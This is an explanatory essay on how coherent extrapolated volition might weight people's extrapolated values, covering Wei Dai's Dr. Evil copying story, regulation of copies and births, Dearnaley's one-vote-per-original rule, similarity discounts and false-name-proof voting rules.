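# Weighting people's extrapolated values by family or founder instead of by individual

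## Extrapolated volition and the problem of people made to gain influence

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do, once its builders can reliably give it any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on what those wishes have in common, rather than simply obeying people's instructions. In the standard version every living human counts equally, so anyone who can bring more people into existence gains influence over the result. A few writers have suggested counting by original person or by family instead.

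### Whose wishes count

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later statement of the proposal, introduces extrapolated volition as what a person would want if they were better informed, more reflective and had longer to think. In its example, someone asks a friend for orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, because the person would have asked for lemonade if they had known what was there. Missing facts are the easy case, but arguments can also change what someone wants. For example, a long talk about what revenge does to a society can weaken a person's desire for it.

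Suppose two people ask for juice, but the friend can carry only one kind. The friend should bring a kind they would both like, if there is one. CEV applies the same idea to humanity. On reflection, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with those choices.

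The designers of an AI have to choose whose volitions it will extrapolate and combine. This set of beings is called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base was everyone alive in 2004, and he added that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He disliked even the idea of giving wise and kind people more weight. The base described on Arbital is all currently existing humans, weighted equally. It includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and excludes animals and the dead.

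A being's weight is how much its extrapolated volition counts when the AI combines the volitions of everyone in the base. Headcount weighting gives every member of the base the same weight. Yudkowsky supported it mainly for its fairness and in the hope that it would give nobody a motive to fight over the AI. A reader commenting on the Arbital page listed some alternatives and the kinds of people who might favor them. A rich woman wants weight to follow present influence. An old-fashioned man wants every human who ever lived to count equally. A woman with many children wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubted that any of these rules, including equal weight for the living, was obvious enough to end the argument.

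Having more weight also doesn't guarantee that a group gets its way. Yudkowsky wrote that a mild, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10%. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, considers a different rule, under which an AI must pick any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. Under that rule, a 51% majority that agrees about everything always gets its first choice.

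### Dr. Evil's archive

The cryptographer Wei Dai wrote "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit", a very short story about headcount weighting. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates it to 3 June 2010, on the forum LessWrong.

In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to build the first machine intelligence. The Institute's AI is in its final tests and will begin CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan and emulate brains, which lets him turn a living mind into software (an upload), but his uploads run far too slowly to help him catch up.

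Then he realizes that he may not need to catch up. CEV gives equal weight to all of humanity, and uploads surely count as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, everyone else would have less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he decides to compress them, since a trillion identical copies of a file can be compressed to little more than the size of one. He worries that the AI might treat identical copies as a single individual, so he gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so the trillion just fits, and he waits for the following week.

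With 7 billion other people, a round figure for the population when Dai wrote, the sum is

$$\frac{7 \times 10^{9}}{7 \times 10^{9} + 10^{12}} = \frac{7}{1007} \approx 0.7\%$$

Dr. Evil's copies hold the other 99.3%. Each ordinary person's weight has fallen from one part in 7 billion to one part in 1,007 billion, a roughly 144-fold drop. A larger population in 2045 would barely help, since the others' combined share stays under 1% until they number about 10.1 billion. Without the compression trick, Dr. Evil's three hundred uploads would have given him about four millionths of one per cent.

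Readers defended CEV in several ways. One pointed out that a trillion Dr. Evils who each want to rule the world want a trillion different things, so their wishes would interfere with one another and the coherent wish of the remaining 1% would prevail. This defense works if each Dr. Evil wants to rule personally. Another reader replied that it fails if they would be content for any Dr. Evil to rule, or if they want the world destroyed. It would also fail for a religious or political cause, where all the copies want the same outcome and don't care which of them brings it about.

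Another hope was that extrapolation would change Dr. Evil, who might no longer be evil if he knew more and had thought longer. A safeguard shouldn't depend on that possibility, and a commenter proposed the conservative assumption that he stays evil after any amount of reflection. Yudkowsky had called it a real possibility that a coherent 80% would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A bloc with 99.3% could presumably do the same, and nobody could redo the vote.

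A subtler reply was that the archived copies have hardly diverged and need computing power before they can become different people, so perhaps the AI should count them only as far as it counts merely possible people. Ordinary humans have possible copies too, far more than a trillion of them. This reply works if the copies are only stored in a compressed file, but not if a wealthier Dr. Evil can afford to run them for a few years.

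Dai explained in the discussion that he wanted to do more than point out a loophole. He had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences and count each person's equally, was seriously wrong, and he took it to be the main philosophical basis for CEV. A reader objected that CEV is a procedure for finding an ethical theory and does not presuppose preference utilitarianism. The reply was that the two share the principles of giving people what they want and giving each individual equal weight. Dr. Evil's plan depends only on those principles, so the reply seems right, at least for this story.

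One commenter accepted the result outright, arguing that once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become most important to give him what he wants. This conflates moral standing, the degree to which a being's interests matter for its own sake, with influence on decisions. A person could hold that every running copy can suffer and that nobody may hurt it, and still deny that making it created a new vote. Similarly, Arbital's proposal leaves animals out of the extrapolation base, but the AI would protect them if the humans in the base would want that on reflection.

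### Copies, engineered offspring and children

The sum above would be the same if the trillion had been babies. One commenter observed that a culture which encourages high birth rates crowds out everyone else just as the copies do. Another thought that unequal birth rates were already shifting values in this way, and cited US Census Bureau projections of the country's ethnic make-up, though such projections don't show what people would want on reflection. A third asked what would happen if the designers fixed the base at some earlier population, such as that of 2000. Groups that had multiplied between 1900 and 2000 would keep their gains, and it is hard to see why those gains are more legitimate than the ones Dr. Evil makes for his own descendants.

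People can also gain outsized influence without intending to. One reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into a trillion branches, each testing a different hypothesis, with a plan to merge them afterwards. If the AI starts before they merge, he dominates the outcome by accident. Parents of large families are mostly in the same position, since few of them are trying to influence the outcome.

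Still, the ways of multiplying people differ a good deal, and an answer that suits one may be absurd for another.

Exact or near-exact copies are the clearest case of people made to gain influence. A copy starts with the original's memories and convictions, so its extrapolated volition will at first be almost the same as the original's. Copying is also fast, taking Dr. Evil less than a week.

Engineered offspring, such as genetically designed children or newly built software people, are new minds with no memories of the maker's life, but the maker chooses some of their dispositions in advance. A resemblance test may fail to identify them, because a designer could vary everything about the offspring except the one conviction that matters. They are also hard to distinguish clearly from children born through ordinary reproduction. One participant in the discussion of Dai's story wanted to count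 only people conceived without technological help, which would exclude everyone born through IVF. Another objected that this meant trusting random mutation over human intelligence.

Raising large numbers of ordinary children to gain influence is slow and expensive, and children often don't keep their parents' opinions. If every couple in a closed community of a thousand people raised six children, each generation would be three times the size of the last. If the other 7 billion people only replaced themselves, the community would outnumber them in the fifteenth generation, after roughly 375 years. That is a long time to carry out a plan, but it is short compared with the future that CEV is supposed to shape. The parents also wouldn't need to wait for the last children to grow up, because the base described on Arbital includes very young children, and a baby born the day before the AI begins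 would have as much weight as an adult.

A founder is the person or original design from which one starts counting. A lineage is a founder together with everyone descended, copied or derived from that founder. Dr. Evil and his archive form one lineage, as do a woman, her children and her forty grandchildren. A lineage cap is any rule that limits a lineage's total weight, however many members it has. If the cap held Dr. Evil's lineage to the weight he had before he started copying, his trillion copies would gain him no extra influence. Families are harder to handle than archives because a child has two parents, each with their own lineage, while a copy has only one original.

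### Three answers, thinly argued

Very little writing addresses lineage caps directly. Dai's story is a few paragraphs long and offers no remedy, as one reader complained at the time. The proposals for counting by original or by family are mostly short forum posts and comments, often a few sentences in a discussion of something else, and most of them concern uploads. Hardly anyone has asked in print what such a rule would mean for a family with nine children. The developed arguments were made without CEV in mind, in fields such as political philosophy, voting theory, demography, pedigree genetics and law.

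Three positions can still be identified. The first counts every person equally and has society limit the creation of new people. *Ideas wanted*, a post by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked LessWrong readers what should happen to "one person, one vote" once software people can be copied repeatedly. One commenter identified a drawback of the first position, replying that a vote for every copy would create a huge artificial restriction on making legal copies at all, even though copying would be very attractive to anyone rich enough to run them. For children, the equivalent restriction would be a limit on births.

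Another position gives a single share to an original and all its copies, or to any cluster of sufficiently similar minds. In *After Alignment*, Dearnaley and Herd discuss Roger Dearnaley's version, in which uploads get only one vote per original human. Dr. Evil's archive would count once. Ordinary children would each keep a full vote, so having more children would still be a slow way to gain influence.

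The last and least defended position gives a fixed share to a whole family, including children. The closest proposal in the forum discussions is a comment suggesting that a person's voting power be divided whenever that person makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", so that the total never grows. The commenter did not say whether a child counts as a flesh copy. If children do count, every birth reduces the weight of the baby's relatives, and once their parents have died, each of ten siblings has a tenth of the weight of an only child.

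## Equal weight for everyone, with limits on how people are created

Headcount weighting gives each of the ten siblings the same weight as the only child. Its defenders still have to explain how to keep Dr. Evil from gaining influence by copying himself, and the obvious answer is to stop him from making the copies.

### A boundary that rivals can accept

Much of the case for headcount weighting is about avoiding conflict. If several groups could each build a very powerful AI, and each expects the others to build one that serves only its makers, they all have a reason to race. They might stop if they could agree on what the AI should do, and it's easier to agree on an option that everyone would think of without negotiating. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point. Arbital presents "the people who are still alive" as a Schelling point for whom to include, since it covers everyone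 involved in present-day politics. Alice can't persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated volition and ignore Bob's, unless Carol expects her own volition to agree with Alice's, so they may as well settle on extrapolating everyone. Even *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post, gives universal CEV full marks as a Schelling point, though it suggests Nobel Prize winners as another group that people might think of.

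The same reasoning counts against enlarging the base. If the designers included animals from the start, they would build in a decision that might be a mistake, whereas people's extrapolated volitions could still choose to include animals later. Arbital acknowledges that this argument alone would justify too much, because the programmers could also use it to leave out everyone except themselves. The difference is that animals don't sponsor the project and won't resent being left out. The dead won't resent it either, and the living can add someone like the physicist Leo Szilard afterwards if a supermajority of their extrapolated volitions favor it.

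Small children can't complain about an AI project either, but Arbital argues for including them, mainly because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems much worse than ignoring the dead. Children will also live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offense if they were left out, and an exception would complicate the boundary of who is included. Arbital applies these reasons to frozen cryonics patients too, if anyone can revive them.

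The grounds for including babies and frozen patients also fit Dr. Evil's copies. A running copy is alive and powerless, and it would have to live in whatever future the AI brought about. Even the compressed copies in the archive look a lot like frozen patients awaiting revival. Anyone who accepts these grounds will find it hard to exclude the copies because of who made them. One reader went further and told Wei Dai that a majority of Dr. Evils really should get its way. On either view, if the copies will have a claim once they exist, the time to act is before then. Another reader made a similar point, objecting that letting Dr. Evil copy himself would be bad for everyone already alive.

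Arbital also describes a safeguard that might defeat Dr. Evil without any limit on copying. After extrapolating everyone, the AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people's decision-making would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. A Dr. Evil who stays evil on reflection would lose nearly all his weight at the second stage. But a zealot who made a trillion copies of himself and sincerely cared about the people he hoped to convert might lose none. The safeguard also departs from equal weight by giving only contributors a veto.

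### Whether equal weight is the obvious choice

The Arbital commenter who listed the rich woman, the old-fashioned man and the mother of many children also objected to the incentives that equal weight creates. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, the natural approach is to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight would instead strip almost every researcher, investor and regulator of most of their influence. The commenter compared the designers to someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to be fair. People could justifiably object whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left them as they were. Economic growth wouldn't settle the matter, because many people care about the world as a whole as well as their own lives, and their wishes for the world compete however rich everyone becomes.

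The brief answer posted on the page referred the commenter to new sections on selfish majorities and on why the base includes everyone, but expressed doubt that these would satisfy him or her. A better reply can start from the purpose of a Schelling point. Equal weight only has to be the rule that people will accept when they can't have their favorite, even if someone can think of a fairer one. The rich woman and the mother have no reason to accept each other's rules, but both might put up with equal weight.

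The mother's rule is also very hard to apply, because someone has to forecast how many descendants each family would have had, and every family gains from a generous forecast. Living people are much easier to count. The reply is weaker against the rich woman, because people with her resources may be able to insist on a larger share. In a later forum discussion, one participant thought it far more likely that a few powerful people would negotiate some ad hoc division. Another answered that the more complicated the division, the harder it is to agree on anything before the race is over.

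That answer also counts against lineage caps. A cap needs family trees, a rule for children with two parents, and a base date on which founders are listed and given their starting weight. People could quarrel over each of these. But "everyone alive" is a simple boundary only while people agree on who counts as a person. With Dr. Evil's archive in the world, it could mean 7 billion people or about a thousand billion. Defenders of headcount weighting therefore have a second reason to keep such copies rare, since doing so preserves the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

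### Change the vote or control creation

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They were writing about elections rather than CEV, and they offered this as one of many tentative propositions, without a detailed argument. The dilemma also applies to CEV, since weighting by headcount gives each person's extrapolated volition one vote.

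Defenders of headcount weighting would keep equal weights and regulate how people are created. They can point out that societies already protect equal votes by restricting how people may change the number of voters. One reader of Dai's story noted that Dr. Evil could get his way more simply by killing everyone who disagreed with him. Nobody would abandon equal votes for that reason, because the usual remedy is to forbid murder, and mass copying could be restricted in the same way.

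Another argument for regulation is that society would probably need it anyway. Bostrom and Shulman think that a universal basic income would soon require limits on the reproduction of digital minds (minds that run on computers). They also want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly, since a company or state that makes minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them. A lineage cap would not help with either problem. If these problems require a licensing system, also using it to protect equal weight would take fairly little extra effort.

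Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagined that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expected societies to restrict such births, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing permits under a quota. Of the two, only a quota would cap the number of new people with weight. A bond would protect the welfare system but do little to limit influence, because a rich founder could post many of them. It would be especially weak for digital minds, which may cost very little to support and so require only a small bond.

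### Policing copies

A licence for copies would have to cover storing a mind as well as running one, since Dr. Evil gives each of his copies a single experience and then keeps the copy in the archive. The authority could limit only the number of new minds, or it could also consider what they want. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer new minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This is sensible general advice, but an authority that granted licences on that basis would be choosing whose extrapolated volitions entered the base, and headcount weighting would no longer be neutral between people's values.

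Detecting illegal copies is the hardest part. If the other 7 billion people each have one unit of weight, illegal copies stay below 1% of the total as long as there are fewer than about 71 million of them. Dr. Evil's archive holds about 14,000 times that many and fits into storage meant for a few hundred uploads. A system that found almost every illegal archive on Earth could therefore still fail by missing one.

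Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, mainly because someone could otherwise imprison or abuse digital minds inside them. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine with full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Anyone could check the inspector's source code. But they note that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. The monitoring would also have to reach every country with enough hardware, since an archive in one place dilutes the weight of people everywhere.

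Ordinary penalties look weak here, because a prison sentence will do little to deter someone who expects an all-powerful AI to be acting on his wishes by next week. Bostrom and Shulman raise a related problem, which is that personal punishment may not deter groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. A reader of Dai's story proposed a harsher deterrent, in which the AI would commit in advance to killing all the clones of anyone who cloned himself a trillion times. If the threat failed and the clones were conscious, carrying it out would mean killing a trillion people for what their original did.

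Denying the copies weight is a more fitting penalty, because it removes the reason for making them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a being came to exist makes no difference to its moral status, but they think the law might limit the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally. The copies could get no weight, or they could share their original's weight, which would apply Dearnaley's rule of one vote per original human only to illegal copies. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar arrangement in which people who duplicate themselves share their voting power with the duplicates.

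Either way, defenders of headcount weighting have to accept an exception to it. If illegal copies had full weight, anyone who evaded detection would keep the extra influence, so regulation of copying seems to need something like a lineage cap as a fallback. Licensed copies would still count in full, which is the main remaining difference from a cap on everyone.

### Engineered embryos and ordinary births

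Engineered embryos are easier to control as long as each one needs a clinic and a pregnancy. A regulator could license the clinics, limit how many embryos they implant for one client, and forbid them to design children for loyalty to a cause. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people already accept the use of education and admonishment to pass on values, but would probably find engineering gametes to instill specific dispositions more controversial. A ban on such designs might therefore win wide support.

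Limits on how people are created would be hard to enforce fully. An inspector might find an edited gene by comparing a child with its parents, but this wouldn't reveal that parents had chosen among their own embryos, because they could have had the same child by chance. A regulator could revoke the clinic's license and fine the parents, but the child would still be as much a person as any other, and taking away its weight would punish it for its parents' offense. A thousand illegally created children among 7 billion people would have almost no effect on the total, so the regulator could give them full weight without rewarding the people responsible much. Artificial wombs would weaken this argument by removing the limit that pregnancy places on the number of children.

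A quota on ordinary births would mean that couples needed permission to have a child, and officials would have to watch for unauthorized pregnancies. To prevent a birth, they would have to force contraception or abortion on people. After a birth, fines would leave less money for the child, and withholding weight from the child would again punish someone who had done nothing wrong. A uniform limit would also fall mostly on communities that value large families. If its stated purpose were to keep those communities from gaining influence, the state would in effect be telling them that it wanted fewer people like them.

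Shulman and Bostrom recognize that the restrictions they consider for digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans. As *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, they defend the restrictions by arguing that people would probably accept similar laws for themselves if they could reproduce as easily. This is a reasonable defense of limits on copying, but it doesn't support limits on ordinary births, because humans reproduce far more slowly than digital minds could.

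Regulating births also achieves the least in the short run. Even with no limit, the closed community of a thousand people with six children per couple would number only 3,000 after one generation. If a badly enforced limit halved their families to three children, they would need 39 generations to outnumber the rest of the world, compared with 15 without it. A badly enforced limit on births can therefore delay this by centuries, while a badly enforced limit on copying may cause no delay. But the centuries of delay matter only if the AI is still counting people by then.

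One question in the forum thread *You perceive, of course, that this destroys the world* is whether the AI should extrapolate once, from the people alive when it starts, or keep updating as the population changes. If it extrapolates once, a defender of headcount weighting can support strict limits on copying people until the AI starts, without restricting births, provided that it starts within a generation or two. If it keeps updating, faster-growing groups would keep gaining weight, and under headcount weighting only a permanent limit on births could stop this.

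## One share for an original and its copies, or for similar minds

If illegal copies can share their original's weight, legal copies can too. In a forum post, *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that an original and all its copies share one weight. Dr. Evil could then make as many copies as he liked without gaining influence, and nobody would have to search private computers to protect equal votes.

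### One unit for each person born

Dearnaley argues that a faithful upload would have the desires of the person it came from, so it would resent being a slave or a second-class citizen. People who expected that treatment would refuse to upload unless they were dying, and would campaign for uploads' rights while still alive. He concludes that society must either prevent uploading or give uploads human rights as nearly as it can. To keep the numbers fair, he allots one vote to each original biological individual. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote. If the person survives, they share their vote with the upload and any further copies.

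In a December 2025 comment, Dearnaley added that people would receive their unit of weight at birth, along with citizenship. Copies could divide the unit, let one of them hold it, or agree on how to cast a single vote. Identical twins would each get a unit, and he said nobody had ever suggested they should share one.

Twins are about as alike genetically as a person and a clone, so genetic resemblance can't distinguish twins from copies. Dearnaley distinguishes copies by how easily they can be made. Anyone with an upload can copy it by finding more hardware, or by running several copies in turn on the same hardware. A child takes years to raise and may end up disagreeing with its parents. By his test, a way of making new people is a threat if it is significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable in its effect on votes than having a baby and raising it to 18 to hold the desired opinions.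 Society could remove the threat without a ban by keeping the method slow, expensive and unpredictable enough.

The test is necessary because some new minds have no original. Software might generate an upload of a person who never existed, and that upload would have nobody's vote to share. Human clones that grew up in a year or two would also fail the test, even though they had been babies, and children whose parents could choose their dispositions might fail it too.

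Sharing one vote also works if copies merge again, which Dearnaley expects to be possible when they have been apart for only hours or months. A commenter on Wei Dai's story recalled an earlier version of Dr. Evil's trick, in which a man called Zaire is about to share a pie equally with two other people. He splits into two copies, collects a quarter of the pie for each, and merges again to own half of it. Under Dearnaley's rule, each copy would get a sixth, so Zaire would end up with the third he was due before he split.

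The post goes further than CEV requires by also making the copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. If a thousand copies shared a unit, torturing one would matter a thousandth as much as torturing someone who had never made a copy, which is hard to accept. Dearnaley worries that an AI that adds up everyone's welfare would favor whoever had the most copies, just as an election would. But a rule for CEV can divide the copies' weight and still give each copy full moral standing.

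Seth Herd raised a different objection in his dialogue with Dearnaley. Two uploads of one person who have lived apart for a thousand years are clearly different people, so it seems wrong to make them share a vote. Dearnaley replied that the rule is meant to discourage copying, and that people who dislike splitting their vote shouldn't copy themselves. This reply has some merit, since a copy at least remembers choosing to be copied, while a child made no such choice. But it doesn't help someone whose upload was copied by a thief.

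Dearnaley later conceded that copies with very different lives should eventually get separate weight, provided that nobody can mass-produce them cheaply. Without that condition, if copies became separate voters after a century, a founder could run a thousand copies of himself for a hundred years and turn one vote into a thousand. The copies might all still support the cause he made them for, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else.

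Herd also argued that the rule only delays the problem, because whichever ideology produces the most offspring with votes will eventually take control, even if it takes a million years. Dearnaley answered that this happens only if the children agree with their parents, so he wasn't much concerned about Quiverfull, an American movement that encourages very large families. Herd accepted the point, assuming that children have good access to information. Dearnaley called his rule a "bandaid" and admitted that it wouldn't be enough if people could cheaply have very many babies and then upload them all.

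### One share for each AI model

The extrapolation base described on Arbital contains only humans, but designers might someday want to include AI systems whose interests matter. A reader replying to one of Dearnaley's later posts suggested that each distinct model made by humans could get one share, split among all its instances (running copies) and successors. The reader thought even this might be much too generous and would need the same restrictions as uploads.

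Counting instances would mean very little. Suppose a company has 30,000 instances of one model running at once. That number depends on how much computing power the company has and how it divides up the work. It would double if the company assigned two instances to every task and drop to zero if the company switched them off for the night, without changing the model's extrapolated values. The reader's rule would give each instance a thirty-thousandth of a share, and the model's total would stay at one share if the number of instances doubled.

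Deciding what counts as a distinct model is harder. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on new examples. If every fine-tuned version got its own share, anyone could buy influence by paying for a short training run, so the original and its fine-tuned versions have to split one share.

But equal sharing creates a new way to take over a share. Suppose a company lets the public download its model, and a group of activists makes 999 fine-tuned versions that favor their cause. If every version gets an equal part, the activists control 99.9% of the original's share. The rule could prevent this by letting each version divide only the weight it already holds, so that the company's own version keeps whatever it doesn't give away. Uploads need the same protection against anyone who steals one and edits the copies.

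Engineers can also merge two models, for example by averaging their trained parameters. A merged model has two originals, as a child has two parents. If each merged model got a new share, two developers could merge their models in a thousand different proportions and gain a thousand shares. If its share came out of the originals' shares, the total would stay the same, but someone would have to decide how much to take from each.

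Successors are the hardest case. A company may train its next model from scratch, perhaps using text that the old one wrote. If the new model counts as a successor, the company's whole line has one share forever, even if the latest model shares none of the first one's values. If it counts as distinct, the company can train many small models and collect a share for each. Dearnaley's test points toward the stricter answer, a single share for the line. A large training run may cost more than raising a child, but a small one can be cheap, and a developer has far more control over a model's opinions than a parent over a child's.

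Dearnaley himself asked how anyone would make sure that superintelligent AIs took only their fraction of the future. He would rather build an AI that cares only about people's welfare and would decline a share if offered one. If people insisted, it would ask them to treat its interests as a scaled copy of everyone else's combined. Its share would then make no difference. For example, if human wishes favored one option over another by three to one, an extra vote split three to one would leave the ratio unchanged. A share therefore matters only for an AI with aims of its own, and Dearnaley would prefer not to build a very powerful AI of that kind.

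### Weighting minds by what they add

Sharing by origin requires knowing which mind came from which. One commenter on Dai's story suggested comparing the minds directly and weighting each by how much it differs from those the AI has already scanned. Because the Dr. Evils are so similar, they would together count for slightly more than one vote, wherever they came from. The commenter hoped this would also better represent the full range of human minds and give large cultures less influence.

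The suggestion didn't include a formula. A simple one would give each new mind a weight of one minus its similarity to the closest mind already counted. If each copy differed from that closest mind by one part in a billion, a trillion copies would have about a thousand votes, not "slightly more than one vote." To keep the archive below two votes, the AI would have to treat each copy's unique experience as less than a trillionth of a mind.

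The result would also depend on the order of scanning, so everyone would want to go first. Suppose Ann has a similarity of one half to both Ben and Cat, who have nothing in common. If the AI scans Ann first, she gets a full vote and the others get half a vote each, for a total of two. If it scans her last, Ben and Cat get full votes and she gets half a vote, for a total of two and a half.

Another reader suggested weighting people by their hours of unique experience. If each of the trillion copies had one unique hour, and the other 7 billion people had lived for 30 years on average, the copies would hold about 0.05% of the weight. But if a wealthier Dr. Evil ran his copies for a year, they would hold about 83%. The rule would also give an eighty-year-old eight times the weight of a ten-year-old, even though age has nothing to do with copying.

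### A discount for shared memberships

Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022), in *Decentralized Society*, propose a discount that doesn't depend on the order in which people come. It is meant for online organisations whose members vote through accounts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, where one person can open many accounts. Each account would hold public tokens that record its owner's jobs, degrees and memberships and can't be sold or given away. Voters with many tokens in common would have less weight, because they might all be one person or, if not, might share a bias or be making the same mistake.

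The formula was written for quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that rewards projects with many donors. A project's total is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. Ten people who give $1 each can bring their project up to $100, while one person who gives $10 gets no match. Quadratic funding is therefore vulnerable to large groups that already cooperate. If most citizens of China each gave $1 to the same cause, that cause would take all the matching money.

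To correct for this, Ohlhaver and colleagues define a correlation score, $s_{k,i}$, as the fraction of person $k$'s memberships that person $i$ shares. They then look for weights $\alpha$ that satisfy one equation for each person $i$:

$$\alpha_i + \sum_{k \neq i} \alpha_k s_{k,i} = 1$$

Each person's weight must equal one when added to the weights of everyone else, with each of those multiplied by how much that other person overlaps with them. Someone who overlaps with no one keeps a full vote.

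In their example, Abdu shares one group with Belle and a different one with Shou. They assume a score of one half between Abdu and Belle in both directions, and one quarter between Abdu and Shou. The equations are

$$\alpha_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_B + \tfrac{1}{4}\alpha_S = 1, \qquad \alpha_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_A = 1, \qquad \alpha_S + \tfrac{1}{4}\alpha_A = 1$$

and the solution is 4/11 for Abdu, 9/11 for Belle and 10/11 for Shou. Together the three count for slightly more than two people, and Abdu has the least weight because he has the most connections.

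The halves and quarters are assumptions, and the general formula gives much stranger weights for the same three people. Belle's only group includes Abdu, so her score toward him is one. Shou shares one of two groups with Abdu, so they each score one half toward the other. Abdu's score toward Belle is also one half. The weights are then 2 for Belle, 2 for Shou and −2 for Abdu. An AI that used these weights would count Abdu's wishes against him. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that their formula is a first attempt and doubtless has vulnerabilities.

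It behaves better in a uniform group, where each of $n$ people has the same score $s$ toward every other member and none toward outsiders. The group's total weight is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}$$

which stays below $1/s$ however large the group grows, as long as $s$ is less than one.

| People in the group | 1% overlap | 10% overlap | 50% overlap | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1 |
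| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

For identical copies, the formula sets the total weight at one but not each copy's share, which matches Dearnaley's rule. Unlike the nearest-neighbor rule, the formula also handles small differences well, since a trillion copies with 99% overlap would have a total weight of only 1.01.

The rest of the table shows the problem with the formula. When the first similarity proposal appeared under Dai's story, another reader imagined elections that worked this way, with "one party, one vote" and the followers of a crank theory having only slightly less influence than the Democrats. The formula has almost exactly this effect. A million people who have a tenth of their memberships in common count as ten, so a nation or a religion could lose nearly all its weight because its members live similar lives.

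This objection seems right about broad similarity. The argument about shared mistakes treats votes as evidence. If two people read the same newspaper, the second person's opinion about which project will help the public adds little to the first's. But a person's weight in CEV is mainly a claim to have their own wishes count. A second person who doesn't want to be killed by a machine adds no information, but has as strong a claim as the first.

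A narrower discount avoids the objection. The AI could apply the discount only to near-copies and ignore any similarity that people might reach by growing up in the same town and voting for the same party. Large parties would keep all their votes, and Dr. Evil's archive would still count about once. But a maker who varied his creations enough to pass as strangers would escape the discount, as would parents who engineered children to agree on a single issue. To catch them, the AI would have to ask why two minds agree and discount only the agreement that one person had arranged, so it would need to know who made whom after all.

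Membership tokens are also easy to manipulate, since people could avoid joining groups or hide the ones they had joined. Ohlhaver and colleagues list both incentives and privacy among their open questions. An AI that extrapolated people's wishes could presumably use what people actually believe instead of the tokens.

They note that a family name could be a token of membership in a family group, and suggest that adolescents and immigrants could begin with tokens that pool them with their families or local communities, then gain a wider vote as their affiliations diversify. A newborn would then add little to the family's weight, and would become a separate voter as it grew up. Copies could become separate voters in the same way, which would answer Herd's worry about uploads that have lived apart for a thousand years. However, ambitious parents could exploit this by sending their children into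 as many different clubs and professions as possible while making sure they all kept one belief.

A variant called pairwise matching needs no tokens. It estimates how closely two donors cooperate from how often and how heavily they fund the same projects, and limits the total subsidy that any pair can attract. But a group of $N$ donors contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the limit on the whole group grows roughly with the square of its size and would be far too high to constrain a trillion copies.

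### When nobody can tell who made whom

If Dr. Evil could erase every trace of where his copies came from, the AI would be like a website that can't tell whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people. Economists and computer scientists have studied what voting rules can achieve in that situation. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes, and say it satisfies participation if nobody ever gains by not voting.

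Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give a short proof that under these two conditions, adding a copy of someone's vote can't change the result. If a voter adds a second vote identical to her first, false-name-proofness means that she can't prefer the new result to the old one. If the second vote instead belongs to another person with the same preferences, participation means that this person can't prefer the old result to the new one. Both people rank all the options in the same way, without ties, so the two results must be the same.

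Repeating the argument shows that adding more votes identical to one already cast never changes the outcome. The rule can take account of which opinions are present, but not of how many people hold them. Any rule that is safe against hidden copies must therefore give people with identical preferences one vote between them, even if none of them has ever copied anyone. This "one party, one vote" result applies to all such rules, not only those based on a similarity formula.

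Such a rule also can't treat all the options alike unless it uses chance. If one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, swapping the names of the options gives the same pair of opinions. A rule that picked A would have to pick A again after the swap, but treating the options alike would require it to pick B.

Letting the voting rule use randomness helps only a little. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* works out exactly which rules remain when voters can also cast extra votes that differ from their first and the rule must treat all options alike. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if they disagree. With two options, if one voter disagrees with a hundred others, each option has an even chance of winning.

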